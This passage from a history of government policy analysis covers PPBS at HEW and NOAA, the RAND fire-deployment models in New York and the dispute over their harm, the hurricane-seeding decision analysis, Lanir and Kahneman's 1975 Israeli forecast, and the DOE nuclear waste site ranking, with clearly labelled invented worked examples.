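Alice Rivlin, an economist who ran planning and evaluation at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1968 and 1969, gave the congressional committee a more favourable account. Her department had some of the advantages that Marvin and Rouse looked for. Its first head of analysis, William Gorham, came from RAND and the Pentagon, and the secretary for most of the period, John Gardner, wanted the work done.

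Gorham also had modest expectations of analysis. He told Congress in 1967 that his staff had not tried to work out whether another million dollars would do more good in health than in education or welfare. He said that if he had ever been naive enough to think this possible, he no longer was. He saw the choice of how much to spend on each, and on whom, as a matter of values and politics. His analysts instead compared programs with similar aims.

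The best-known result is a 1966 comparison of programs to prevent death and disease. Robert Grosse, who led the department's health analysis, described it in the same collection. A campaign to persuade people to wear seat belts would cost about $90 for each death it prevented, compared with about $3,500 for cervical cancer programs and about $43,000 for colorectal cancer programs.

These figures depend on a decision to count deaths, so arthritis, which disables many people but kills few, hardly appears in the ranking. When the analysts instead added up the medical costs and lost earnings that each program would save, arthritis returned about $42 for every dollar spent and cervical cancer about $9. No analyst can say which measure is right. But the seat belt campaign came first on both, with a program for other restraint devices in cars close behind. The most expensive way of preventing a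 death cost nearly 500 times as much as the cheapest, and that gap should remain even if the estimates contain large errors.

The ranking might not hold once the error in the seat belt figure is corrected. That figure assumed that a publicity campaign would get people to wear seat belts. Leon Robertson and colleagues tested such a campaign in *A Controlled Study of the Effect of Television Messages on Safety Belt Use* (1974). They showed seat belt messages to households on one of a town's two television cables, then observed belt use in both groups. The messages made no difference. If a campaign saves nobody, its cost per life saved is infinite, and the program at the top of the table belongs at the bottom.

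In *Systematic Thinking for Social Action* (1971), Rivlin wrote that analysts had become much better at measuring social problems and at showing who pays for a program and who gains. But they had made little progress in comparing the benefits of different programs, and they knew little about how to make a school or a clinic more effective. Her diagnosis was close to Wildavsky's, but she thought the government could acquire the missing knowledge. She proposed experiments that would try different ways of providing a service and measure the results.

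### The end of the requirement, and what outlived it

PPBS ended on June 21, 1971, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had replaced the Budget Bureau the year before, sent out its yearly budget instructions. Agencies no longer had to submit program memoranda, multiyear plans, special studies or crosswalk tables. Schick noted in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that OMB's memorandum didn't mention PPBS by name.

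He identified several causes. The government had introduced PPBS everywhere at once with little preparation, its promoters had been arrogant towards experienced budget officials, and analysts, data and leadership had been scarce. The cause he stressed was that PPBS never became part of the routines officials used to prepare and justify budgets. Analysts worked alongside the budget makers but had little influence on them. In 1969 he had argued that routine budget work displaces analysis, and in 1973 he described how completely this had happened.

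The analysis offices did better than the program budgeting system that created them. Johnson had wanted each agency's planning staff to report to the agency's head. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, describes the same assumption in the Pentagon, that analysts belonged at the top of the organisation and would work for its senior executives. An office like that doesn't need a program budget, as long as the head of the agency has questions for it to answer.

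Gorham and Rivlin's office is the clearest case. When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, analysts from the Johnson years in that department and in the government's anti-poverty agency drafted a plan for a guaranteed minimum income for families with children. Nixon adopted a version of it as the Family Assistance Plan. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but the Senate did not. The analysts had changed what a president proposed, which most program memoranda did not do, and they had done it through proposed legislation rather than the yearly budget.

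The office continued for decades after the department was renamed Health and Human Services. In March 2025 the department announced that it would merge the office with its health research agency.

### Canada

Canada took up the American system while Washington was losing interest in it. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, published a guide to planning, programming and budgeting in 1969 and had a branch of its staff carry out cost-benefit studies and evaluations. Canada also went further than the United States by putting the program layout into the official estimates on which Parliament voted, so departments did not prepare separate budgets for the analysts and the legislature.

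In 1976 the Auditor General nevertheless told Parliament that both it and the government had lost or were close to losing effective control of the public purse. By the end of the decade the government had brought in a different system, which set spending limits for broad policy areas and left groups of ministers to work within them, though the estimates kept the program layout. Congress's attachment to its old accounts was an obstacle in Washington, but the Canadian case suggests that removing it would not have been enough.

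### The revival at NOAA

In 2002 another civilian agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service and manages ocean fisheries, adopted a program budgeting system modelled on the Pentagon's. NOAA's parts overlap a great deal, and the system was meant to coordinate them without a reorganisation. NOAA's head, Conrad Lautenbacher, was a retired vice admiral who had run the Navy's resource planning. The agency created an Office of Program Planning and Integration, led by an assistant administrator, to support the work.

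NOAA had the committed agency head that Marvin and Rouse thought most important, and it had more time than Johnson gave any agency. Yet *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting* (West, Lindquist and Mosher-Howe, 2009) reports much the same difficulties as in the 1960s. The system had made NOAA's goals clearer and improved communication between its divisions. But it took a great deal of time and effort, some staff thought it harmed the agency's scientific mission, and it had so far done little to change who got the money or who did what.

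NOAA's own review, *An Evaluation of NOAA's Planning, Programming, Budgeting & Execution System (PPBES)* (Matlock, Abreu and colleagues, 2015), found similar difficulties. It drew on a 2008 questionnaire answered by dozens of the agency's leaders, and on a focus group of staff who worked on the system every day. Respondents called the system cumbersome, confusing, painful and oppressive. Most of the people doing the work had other jobs and were not trained in program analysis.

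Staff also saw a gap between the people who planned and the people who prepared and spent the budget. The planners heard too little about how others had used their priorities or what Congress had finally appropriated. Schick described a very similar problem in 1973. Staff believed that comparisons between programs favoured those whose results were easy to count and put research at a disadvantage, a complaint closer to Wildavsky's.

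Many offices thought the purpose of the exercise was to increase their budgets. Matlock and colleagues call this a misperception, and it was not the official purpose. But each office knew a strong case for its own program might bring in more money, while an honest comparison might send the money elsewhere. Unsurprisingly, the interests of individual offices still dominated the discussion.

The review recommended improving the system rather than abolishing it, and noted that federal law would require NOAA to have some kind of performance budgeting anyway. One of the review's two chairmen was a senior official in the planning office that ran the system, which makes the complaints it printed more credible than its recommendation. The reviewers could not do a formal cost-benefit analysis of the system, and found that after six years the agency had no agreed measure of the system's success. NOAA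 later replaced the system with Strategy Execution and Evaluation.

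## Computer models for city government, 1964 to 1976

While federal agencies struggled with their program memoranda, some American cities paid outside analysts to build computer models. The analysts could spend years on one subject and had no budget deadline to meet. San Francisco and Pittsburgh hardly used the models they commissioned to guide urban renewal, but New York used models of its fire service to choose which fire companies to close.

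### Urban renewal in San Francisco and Pittsburgh

Cities had been clearing slums one site at a time, often with little idea of where the residents would go. Starting in 1959, the federal Community Renewal Program paid up to two-thirds of the cost of studying a whole city's needs. San Francisco hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, whose early work appears in the 393-page *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963).

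The firm also built a simulation model of the housing market. *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* (Robinson, Wolfe and Barringer, 1965) describes the model, which imitated the choices of individual owners and households and then added the effects of public policy. If the city planned to clear 500 cheap flats, for example, the model was supposed to show how the rest of the housing stock would change and who would live in it. The model left out transport, so a flat ten minutes from work counted the same as one an hour away.

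Pittsburgh's modellers wanted to predict where people would live and work. They extended a method by the economist Ira Lowry, which started with the jobs that depend on customers outside the city. The computer placed homes for the workers in those jobs within reach of their work, added shops to serve the homes, added homes for the shop workers, and repeated the steps until the totals stopped changing. The Pittsburgh version also simulated how the city would change over several years, so that planners could follow the effects of a renewal project.

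Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND, interviewed people who had worked on such projects. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970), he found that they had vastly different outlooks, that salesmanship had played a part, and that the models had technical and theoretical faults. His book *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973) criticises the San Francisco and Pittsburgh models at length. It judges them on pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds, according to DeLeon's *Problems in Urban Modeling* (1973).

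Neither model became a working planning tool. Their technical faults alone might have prevented this, but better programming would not have made the participants agree on what the models were for. Brewer (1972), in *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management*, concluded from other cities' experience that the main constraints on urban analysis were political, economic, administrative and operational.

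The participants still benefited from the projects. In San Francisco, the consultants earned their fee and published a book, Arthur D. Little's *Community renewal programming* (1966). The planning department got federal money and a lot of data. Elected officials could point to a modern study of the slums while they put off the hard choices. The American Planning Association's *The Community Renewal Program* had mentioned one such choice, whether to open the whole city's housing market to minority families. It quoted an observer who thought the program could end up as working papers in an agency's files if local leaders avoided such issues. A long technical project made these issues easier to avoid, whether or not anyone had commissioned it for that reason.

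### Lee's seven sins

Experts who appraised the San Francisco model at the time still believed that analysts could model a city if they had the right technology, according to *Simulating renewal*, a history of the project. Douglass Lee, a planning scholar, did not. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), he argued that large urban models had in general achieved none of their goals and that there was little reason to expect better. For any purpose that modellers proposed, planners could either get the information more cheaply or ask a more useful question. He listed seven "sins":

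| Sin | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model has to cover a whole city and serve too many purposes |
| Grossness | The results are too coarse for the decision at hand |
| Hungriness | The model needs more data than the city can supply |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations don't behave as their authors believe |
| Complicatedness | Errors spread from part to part, and modellers add fixes to keep the results plausible |
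| Mechanicalness | Rounding errors and the computer's step-by-step procedure distort the results |
| Expensiveness | The answers cost more than they are worth |

Hungriness, mechanicalness and expensiveness came largely from the limits of the computers and records of the time. Grossness did too in part, since a faster computer can model a city in smaller zones. The other three are design mistakes, and more computing power makes it easier to build models that have them.

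Modellers conceded some of this. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) acknowledges the criticism that the field had spent heavily without producing practical tools, but defends models limited to one part of the urban system. The modellers later gained some support when several regional planning agencies, including Seattle's, adopted a land-use simulation called UrbanSim, which Lee's forecast gave no reason to expect. The argument has continued, however. A commentary in a planning journal, *Forty years after Lee's Requiem* (2014), asks in its subtitle whether the field is "beyond the seven sins". *Mind the hubris* (2022) lists four dangers of making models of any kind ever more detailed: growing uncertainty, opacity, exhausted computing power and modellers' attachment to their own models.

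Lee advised analysts to start from a particular policy problem and build simple models that their users could understand. The fire analysts in New York were starting to work in much the same way.

### The New York City-RAND Institute

John Lindsay became mayor of New York in 1966. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, who also brought program budgeting to the city, wanted a research institute for municipal problems, and RAND wanted work outside defence. The city and RAND began working together in 1968 and jointly appointed the new institute's trustees (Walker, 1975, *The Deployment of Emergency Services*).

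Peter Kolesar was one of the institute's fire analysts, and Linda Green later built a police model with him. In *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, Green and Kolesar (2004) recall that the institute faced hostility in the city. Some agency staff thought the analysts were the mayor's spies, and the unions called them efficiency experts with stopwatches. The comptroller, Abraham Beame, who had lost the mayoral election to Lindsay, openly opposed the institute.

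The fire department, however, needed help. Alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters had hardly changed. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year. The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of punch-card records that nobody had analysed. They first built an elaborate simulation of the whole service. But the biggest decisions, about how many companies the city needed and where, came to depend on much simpler formulas, which the analysts trusted partly because they had checked them against the simulation.

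### Distance and time

*Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, a 1973 paper by Kolesar and the project's leader, Edward Blum, relates distance to the number of companies. In its simplest form:

average distance = k × √(area ÷ companies free to respond)

With four times as many companies, each covers a quarter of the area, and the average trip is half as long. The constant k depends on the street pattern and where the firehouses are. To turn distance into time, the analysts assumed that an engine speeds up, cruises and slows down. *Determining Relation Between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) gives the average time as 2√(D/a) for a short trip of distance D, where a is the acceleration. If the trip is long enough for the engine to reach cruising speed v, the average time is v/a + D/v.

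In an invented example, two districts each cover 16 square miles. The busy district has 18 fire companies, nine of which are usually at a fire. The outlying district has five, one of which is usually at a fire. In both districts, k is 0.6, and engines accelerate by half a mile a minute every minute until they reach a cruising speed of 0.7 miles a minute. The city closes two companies in one of the districts, and the number at fires stays the same.

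| District | Free companies | Average distance, miles | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, before | 9 | 0.80 | 152 |
| Busy, after | 7 | 0.91 | 162 |
| Outlying, before | 4 | 1.20 | 187 |
| Outlying, after | 2 | 1.70 | 229 |

Closing two companies adds about 10 seconds to each trip in the busy district and 43 in the outlying one. A fire chief who wants equal service would close the companies in the busy district, where engines would still arrive sooner than they do now in the outlying district. But if the busy district has ten times as many fires, closing companies there adds 100 seconds of total delay for every 43 seconds that closing them in the outlying district would add. A chief who wants the least total delay would therefore close the outlying companies. The formula doesn't determine which aim is right. Kenneth Rider, another of the analysts, later built a version that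 let managers set the balance between the two aims.

### What the city adopted

*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, the city also began sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. According to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times*, the decisions to disband and move companies were based partly on the travel-time analysis. Green and Kolesar estimated that the project saved $5 million a year and cost about $500,000 a year, less than a single fire company cost.

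The department later adopted a program that suggests which companies to move temporarily when a large fire leaves an area uncovered. Chiefs used it on September 11, 2001, when about half the city's companies had gone to the World Trade Center. Other cities also adopted the institute's work. Chaiken (1977), in *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, followed six models for eighteen months. More than half the agencies that acquired a model used it, and with one exception nearly all users changed their operations because of it. Even allowing for Chaiken's part in building the models, this is far more instrumental use than most federal program memoranda received.

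The city did not adopt all of the analysts' proposals. Alarms peaked in the evening, but the number of fire companies on duty was the same around the clock. The analysts proposed several ways to fix this, and the firefighters' union defeated them all. A similar plan for patrol cars also failed at the police department, where the analysts never won the trust of the most powerful commanders.

By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closings. The department used the institute's models to look for the closings that would do the least damage. The institute closed in September 1975, but its last fire model, which compared individual firehouse sites, was central to later rounds of closings. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978 and ten companies permanently disbanded. They say that other considerations, "some overtly political",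 also affected the choices. The union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, and the analysis helped the city win. Because the city used the models both to help choose the companies and to help defend the choice, it is hard to separate instrumental from symbolic use here.

### The dispute over harm

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease in cities, have campaigned against the models since the 1970s. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), excerpted from their 1998 book, they argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings in poor, mostly Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods. They believe the policy killed thousands, directly and indirectly. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* describes a South Bronx neighbourhood that had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The publisher of Flood's *The Fires* blames the withdrawal of fire protection,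 "all based on RAND's computer modeling systems", for displacing more than 600,000 people.

The modellers reject this. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), a letter to *Management Science*, the Wallaces questioned the team's competence. The modellers complained in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the couple had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years. Green and Kolesar present the models as a way to limit the damage from cuts that the city was going to make anyway.

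The models can't have caused the whole disaster. Alarms had almost doubled before the institute changed anything, and the Wallaces themselves say that fires began to spread like a contagion in 1968, four years before the first closings. By 1969 landlords were abandoning buildings in large numbers. But closing fire companies could still have made the disaster worse, and the modellers' main evidence that it didn't is about response times rather than lives or buildings lost.

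RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* reports that in frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires already serious when firefighters arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. The extra tenth of a mile in the busy district would raise that share by only about half a percent. This estimate leaves out the city's other cuts, such as smaller first responses and, in 1975, smaller crews. It also assumes a fixed number of fires. If slower responses let enough fires spread to keep one more company busy, the busy district's delay would be 16 seconds instead of 10, which would let still more fires spread. The Wallaces' case depends on this kind of feedback, and a formula that holds the number of busy companies fixed cannot test it.

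### Faults in the models and in their use

The basic fault in the models was using response time to measure success. In 1975 the analysts admitted that they presumed shorter times would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*). One of them, Edward Ignall, had earlier proposed checking distance against records of property damage. According to Thomson, the measure misled the city because the department had put new companies where fires were most common when budgets grew. Those areas therefore had the fastest responses, which made them look overprotected when budgets shrank.

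The data had weaknesses too. According to the Wallaces, the analysts timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine. The analysts concluded that regional traffic and the hour of day made little difference to speed, but this sample was poor evidence about the Bronx. They also measured response time only until a unit reached the alarm box, though getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in crowded tenements. They balanced response times only between districts in the same hazard class, but the classes were so broad that Riverdale in the Bronx shared one with Astoria in Queens.

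Other problems came from how officials used the models. The Wallaces say that the city based the 1972 and 1974 cuts solely on the regional formula. If so, the city relied on the formula too heavily. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies*, a guide to Rider's version, says that the model can help in the first steps of a study but cannot evaluate specific locations. According to the Wallaces, city officials also presented the models as too complicated for citizens to follow, although the hardest mathematics in them was a square root. Neighbourhoods with political influence and the means to find their own experts got some companies reopened, but poorer neighbourhoods mostly did not.

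The modellers could not always control how officials used their work. In 1981 the mayor's office hired Green and Kolesar to study putting one police officer in each patrol car instead of two. They found that the city would need about 40% more cars on the street, doubted that the dispatchers could cope, and recommended a small trial. The mayor's office wanted the whole program before an election. When Green and Kolesar refused to support it, the office withheld part of their pay and threatened to sue for the model so that it could hire an analyst who would support the program.

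In 2003 Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six more fire companies, again with support from the siting model. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data had confirmed the model's predictions. But when Green and Kolesar visited the department, they found that the program no longer weighted response times by the number of fires in each area, and nobody there understood the old code well enough to restore the weighting. The staff were adjusting the results by hand.

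## Decision analysis in foreign policy and nuclear waste siting, 1970s and 1980s

Fire chiefs using New York's models still had to decide for themselves which delays mattered most. Decision analysis, in the narrow sense, includes such value judgments in the calculation. In the 1970s and 1980s, its practitioners tried it on foreign policy and nuclear waste siting, where decisions were harder to reverse than closing a firehouse.

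### Whether to seed a hurricane

From 1962 the US Navy and the Commerce Department ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. Scientists expected the silver iodide to freeze cloud water that was still liquid below its freezing point. The heat released would warm the air outside the storm's core, which they thought would slow its strongest winds. In August 1969 they seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days, and the winds fell both times. The US Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY Annual Report 1970* (1971) calls the results extremely encouraging but "by no means conclusive", since a hurricane's winds can change as much without seeding.

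The project's rules allowed seeding only if the storm had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 18 hours. The stated reasons were scientific. A storm seeded far out would return to its natural state before it reached anyone, and contact with land changes a hurricane enough to confuse the measurements. But the rule also prevented the project from seeding the storms people most wanted weakened.

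Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North studied whether the government should go further. Their colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute briefed NOAA on the work in January 1971, and *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* appeared in *Science* the next year. Myron Tribus, an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, was sympathetic. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he recommended decision analysis over the usual statistical design of experiments because decision analysis accounts for the cost of the experiments.

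In a decision tree for this problem, seeding changes the probabilities of different winds at landfall but not the damage each would do. With invented numbers, the tree might look like this:

```
Leave the storm alone
├── winds rise,  0.25: $300m damage
├── no change,   0.50: $100m damage
└── winds fall,  0.25:  $20m damage     expected damage $130m

Seed the storm
├── winds rise,  0.15: $300m damage
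├── no change,   0.35: $100m damage
└── winds fall,  0.50:  $20m damage     expected damage  $90m
```

Seeding a storm saves $40 million on average, far more than the flights would cost. But 15% of the time, a seeded storm grows stronger and hits a city. Nobody could then prove that the seeding was harmless, and people who lost their houses could sue the government. A storm is more likely to grow stronger and hit a city if the government leaves it alone, but nobody blames the government for that damage.

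Howard, Matheson and North treated this responsibility as a cost that the government could add to the damage. In the invented example, if the government adds a surcharge whenever a seeded storm strengthens, seeding remains the better choice until the surcharge reaches about $267 million. At that point, the government would be treating the damage as nearly twice as bad because it had intervened. If the public would also blame the government for storms that seeding failed to weaken, a 50% surcharge on the damage in both cases makes leaving the storm alone just as good.

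One reason for a surcharge above zero is that seeding may move harm from one group of people to another. Expected damage is a total, so it doesn't show who suffers the harm. Someone whose house would have survived the natural storm has a real complaint even if seeding lowered the average loss. The argument for a zero surcharge is that losing a roof is the same loss whoever caused it, so a surcharge protects officials to the detriment of residents.

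Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011) recall in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* that the 1972 article described seeding as a "great responsibility" for policy makers. The article nevertheless recommended allowing it in an emergency. It argued that officials could not escape responsibility by doing nothing, since refusing to permit seeding would also expose people to danger. The government never seeded a hurricane to protect a city. Stormfury seeded only one more hurricane after Debbie and ended in 1983.

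The officials' caution looks better now than it did in 1972. According to NOAA, the project seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10% to 30%. That result is strong evidence for seeding only if unseeded hurricanes rarely weaken that much. If they did so on one day in ten, and the days were independent, the chance of four or more such days out of eight would be about 0.5%. At four days in ten, it would be about 41%. In the mid-1980s, observations of unseeded hurricanes suggested that the scientists had mistaken natural changes for the effects of seeding, and that hurricanes contained too little supercooled water for seeding to have much chance of working.

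The tree's most important probabilities were therefore probably wrong. If seeding has no effect, the tree's two halves are identical, and even a small cost for responsibility makes leaving the storm alone the better choice. The analysts could hardly have known this in 1972, when Hurricane Debbie was almost their only evidence. Still, Tribus had complained that cloud-seeding experimenters flew about half their missions without seeding, regardless of the expense, and observations without seeding did the most to answer whether seeding affects hurricanes.

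Klima and colleagues returned to the subject with a different technology, floating pumps that would cool the sea surface in front of a storm. They created 27 storms from the track of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, by applying three possible changes each to its direction, forward speed and wind speed. If the pumps worked as advertised, they could reduce net losses from an intense storm more than strengthening buildings would. But natural variation made more difference than either measure, so a storm could still intensify after the government had tried to weaken it. Storm shutters don't raise the same problem of blame, because they don't alter the storm and homeowners can decide how much protection they want.

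### What would follow if the talks failed

In early 1975 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, was travelling between Egypt and Israel to negotiate an agreement. He told the Israelis that the CIA expected dire consequences for the region if the talks failed, and Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed. The Israeli foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical. Israel's intelligence services had failed to foresee the war of October 1973, which killed more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers in three weeks, and Allon wanted his own analysis.

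The request went to Zvi Lanir, who led a new planning centre in the foreign ministry. He brought in Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist at the Hebrew University who studied errors of judgment and later won a Nobel prize. Their work stayed classified for years. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, published in a CIA journal, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe themselves as "naively enthusiastic" at the start.

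They didn't ask the minister to put numerical values on war or territory, a standard part of decision analysis, because they thought this completely unrealistic for strategic decisions. Instead they planned to show him how likely various feared or hoped-for events were, and how those probabilities depended on the talks. They compared the result to the dials in a cockpit, which let a pilot notice changes quickly.

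They settled on five contingencies with Allon. The talks might succeed, or they might fail in one of four ways: through Egyptian demands about Egypt itself, through Egyptian demands on behalf of other Arab states, through Israeli rigidity, or because the Americans gave up early without blaming either side. In the first three kinds of failure, blame meant the American mediators' view of who was at fault. Israel couldn't choose which contingency occurred, but its conduct in the talks could make some more likely. If failure looked very damaging, the government would have a reason to concede more.

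Lanir's staff proposed events that might seriously worry a leader. Each had to be definite enough for a clairvoyant to say whether it would happen, and the team removed any event that another one implied. They ended up with 22, including all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan, American recognition of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and a Soviet threat to use nuclear weapons if war broke out.

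Graduate students then interviewed 19 people for about three hours each: intelligence analysts from the ministry, academic specialists, and ministry staff who did not work on the subject. The interviewers used an imaginary wheel of fortune to estimate how likely each person thought war was. A person who would rather bet on war than on the pointer stopping in a marked fifth of the wheel must think war more than 20% likely. The team finished the interviews in two working days and had a report of under 2,000 words three or four days later.

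The experts thought the outcome of the talks made no difference to 12 of the 22 events. For seven it mattered whether the talks succeeded, and for the other three it also mattered how the talks failed. They saw a higher chance of war as the main harm from failure, though they did not consider war very likely in any case. To the surprise of Lanir and Kahneman, the analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as everyone else, and hawks' answers were hard to tell from doves'.

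When the two men presented the report, the ministry's director-general looked at the effect of failure on the chance of war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." His response shocked them. If a new war had killed as many Israeli soldiers as the last one, an increase of ten percentage points would have meant about 230 more expected deaths among soldiers, before counting any other losses. A government that accepted the estimate should have been willing to concede a good deal to avoid that increase.

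Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he also said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder. That is conceptual use, and there is no sign that the report changed a decision. His reaction also fits Buede's point about the value of taking part. The experts said the questions had forced them to rethink their views, whereas Allon had helped to frame the question but then received a finished document.

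The talks broke down in March 1975, and President Ford blamed Israel. He announced a reassessment of American policy and held up new arms agreements. The experts had thought that if the talks failed in this way, the most likely first event was a joint American and Soviet move to convene a peace conference. Instead, a crisis between Israel and the United States came first. That was also on their list, and one outcome isn't enough to show that their ranking was wrong. Egypt and Israel signed an agreement in September, and the year passed without a war.

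When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report three decades later, they decided that its central numbers were "profoundly flawed". The probabilities were far too close to 50% to take literally. Worse, the experts had apparently answered an easier question than the one on the form. They said that failure of the talks made war more likely, because the connection was obvious, but not that it made the fall of the Jordanian or Saudi regime more likely, although war would have shaken both regimes. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had judged the direct effect of the talks on each event and ignored the effects that would come through a war.

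They may judge their experts a little too harshly. Suppose that failure raised the chance of war from 20% to 30%, and that war raised the chance of a regime falling from 10% to 40%. The regime would then have a 16% chance of falling if the talks succeeded and a 19% chance if they failed. An expert who thinks in round numbers would report no difference. If failure adds only ten points to the chance of war, it cannot add more than ten points to the chance of anything else through war. So rounding could partly explain the missing connections. Either way, the numbers were a poor basis for deciding what to concede, and the director-general's lack of interest in them did less harm than it seemed to at the time.

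### Five sites for nuclear waste

In the third case, which was larger and more public, the analysts did put values on everything. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for the country's first underground repository, then recommend three of them to the president for detailed study (Department of Energy, 1986). Each study meant sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository, at least 1,000 feet, and testing the rock there. The department expected each study to cost more than $500 million.

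In draft reports of December 1984, the department ranked five sites using three simple ways of combining scores. Many people objected to the methods, so the department redid one of them as a multiattribute utility analysis. A board of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed how the department applied the method.

For the years before the repository closed, the analysts considered deaths among workers and the public, damage to landscapes, wildlife and historic places, disruption to nearby towns, and the costs of building the repository and transporting the waste. For the period after closure, they considered how much radioactive material would escape in the first 10,000 years and in the following 90,000. Nobody could measure this, so experts judged how each site would perform in scenarios such as undisturbed conditions or an earthquake.

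In its simplest form, the formula for combining such judgments is a weighted sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the site's score on the first objective, from 0 for the worst outcome considered to 100 for the best, and k₁ is that objective's weight. The weights add up to 1. Each one reflects how much it matters to go from the worst outcome to the best on its objective, compared with the same move on the others. Adding the weighted scores is justified only if the value of an improvement on one objective doesn't depend on how the site does on the others. For instance, preventing a death must be worth as much at an expensive site as at a cheap one.

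A reduced example has three invented sites and three objectives:

| Site | Isolation of waste (weight 0.5) | Safety before closure (0.2) | Cost (0.3) | Total | Total without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 90 | 88.0 | 61.0 |
| B | 99 | 80 | 70 | 86.5 | 65.5 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 20 | 67.5 | 61.5 |

Isolation has the largest weight, but all three sites do well on it, so it separates the best from the worst by only two points in the total. Cost separates them by 21 points. Without cost, B comes first and C moves ahead of A. A reader who looked only at the weights would think the sites were ranked mainly by long-term safety.

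The weights also imply a dollar value for a human life. Suppose the safety scale runs from 100 deaths to none, and the cost scale covers a range of $10 billion. A hundred deaths then count for 20 points and $10 billion for 30, so preventing one death is worth about $67 million. A lower value per death would give cost even more influence. The Department of Energy reported how its results changed with different trade-offs between deaths and money, so critics could at least see and dispute those trade-offs.

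The actual ranking was as follows:

| Rank | Site | Rock | Recommended for study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | tuff (compacted volcanic ash) | yes |
| 2 | Richton Dome, Mississippi | salt dome | no |
| 3 | Deaf Smith County, Texas | bedded salt | yes |
| 4 | Davis Canyon, Utah | bedded salt | no |
| 5 | Hanford, Washington | basalt | yes |

Much of this ranking came from construction cost. The experts expected very little radioactive material to escape from any of the sites, so the sites differed little in long-term safety. Building at Hanford, however, was estimated to cost billions of dollars more than building at Yucca Mountain. The department also calculated the results assuming that every site cost the same.

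The ranking depended heavily on cost, which would be reasonable if the sites were equally safe. But safety, the objective most people cared about, had the weakest evidence. Nobody had yet sunk a shaft at any site to test its safety, which was the purpose of the next stage.

The department had an argument for recommending the site that ranked last. It was choosing three sites to study, and a good set of three need not consist of the three best individual sites. If the other two were in the same kind of rock and that rock proved unsuitable, both could be ruled out at once. The 1982 Act also told the department to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable.

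This is sound in principle, but the case for Hanford depended on how likely the salt sites were to fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tuff site has a 30% chance of failing its detailed study and the basalt site at Hanford has a 50% chance. There is a 20% chance that a problem with salt rules out every salt site, and if it doesn't, each salt site still has a 10% chance of failing on its own. The chance that tuff and two salt sites all fail is then about 6.2%, and replacing one salt site with the much weaker basalt site reduces it to 4.2%. But if each salt site were just as likely to fail, but independently of the other, the chance for tuff and two salt sites would be only 2.4%, and the same replacement would increase the risk.

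The argument for variety of rock does not explain the choice of Deaf Smith, however. Of the five sites, Yucca Mountain was in tuff, Hanford was in basalt and the other three were in salt, so the department could have had three kinds of rock by choosing Yucca Mountain, Hanford and any of the salt sites. The highest-ranked salt site was Richton Dome in Mississippi, though the department may have had other good reasons to prefer Deaf Smith in Texas.

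A real portfolio analysis would also have compared studying three sites at once with studying them one at a time. Studying three at once would cost $1.5 billion, at $500 million each. If the department studied the tuff site first, a salt site only if tuff failed, and the basalt site only if both had failed, the expected cost with the same invented numbers would be about $690 million. The chance of ending up with no usable site would be no higher, but finding one could take longer. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who had worked on the ranking, published a calculation of this kind in 1987. He complained that the department had chosen its portfolio without analysing it. He found that studying the sites in sequence would be much cheaper, and he also identified a better set of three.

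The Department of Energy had said in the foreword that the analysis would not be the sole basis for its decision. This was honest, but it made the decision hard to check. Opponents in Congress and in Washington State accused the department of overriding its own study to keep Hanford, a federal nuclear reservation since the Second World War, under consideration. On the day the recommendations became public, the department also suspended its search for a second repository, which had focused on states further east, and western politicians suspected a political motive.

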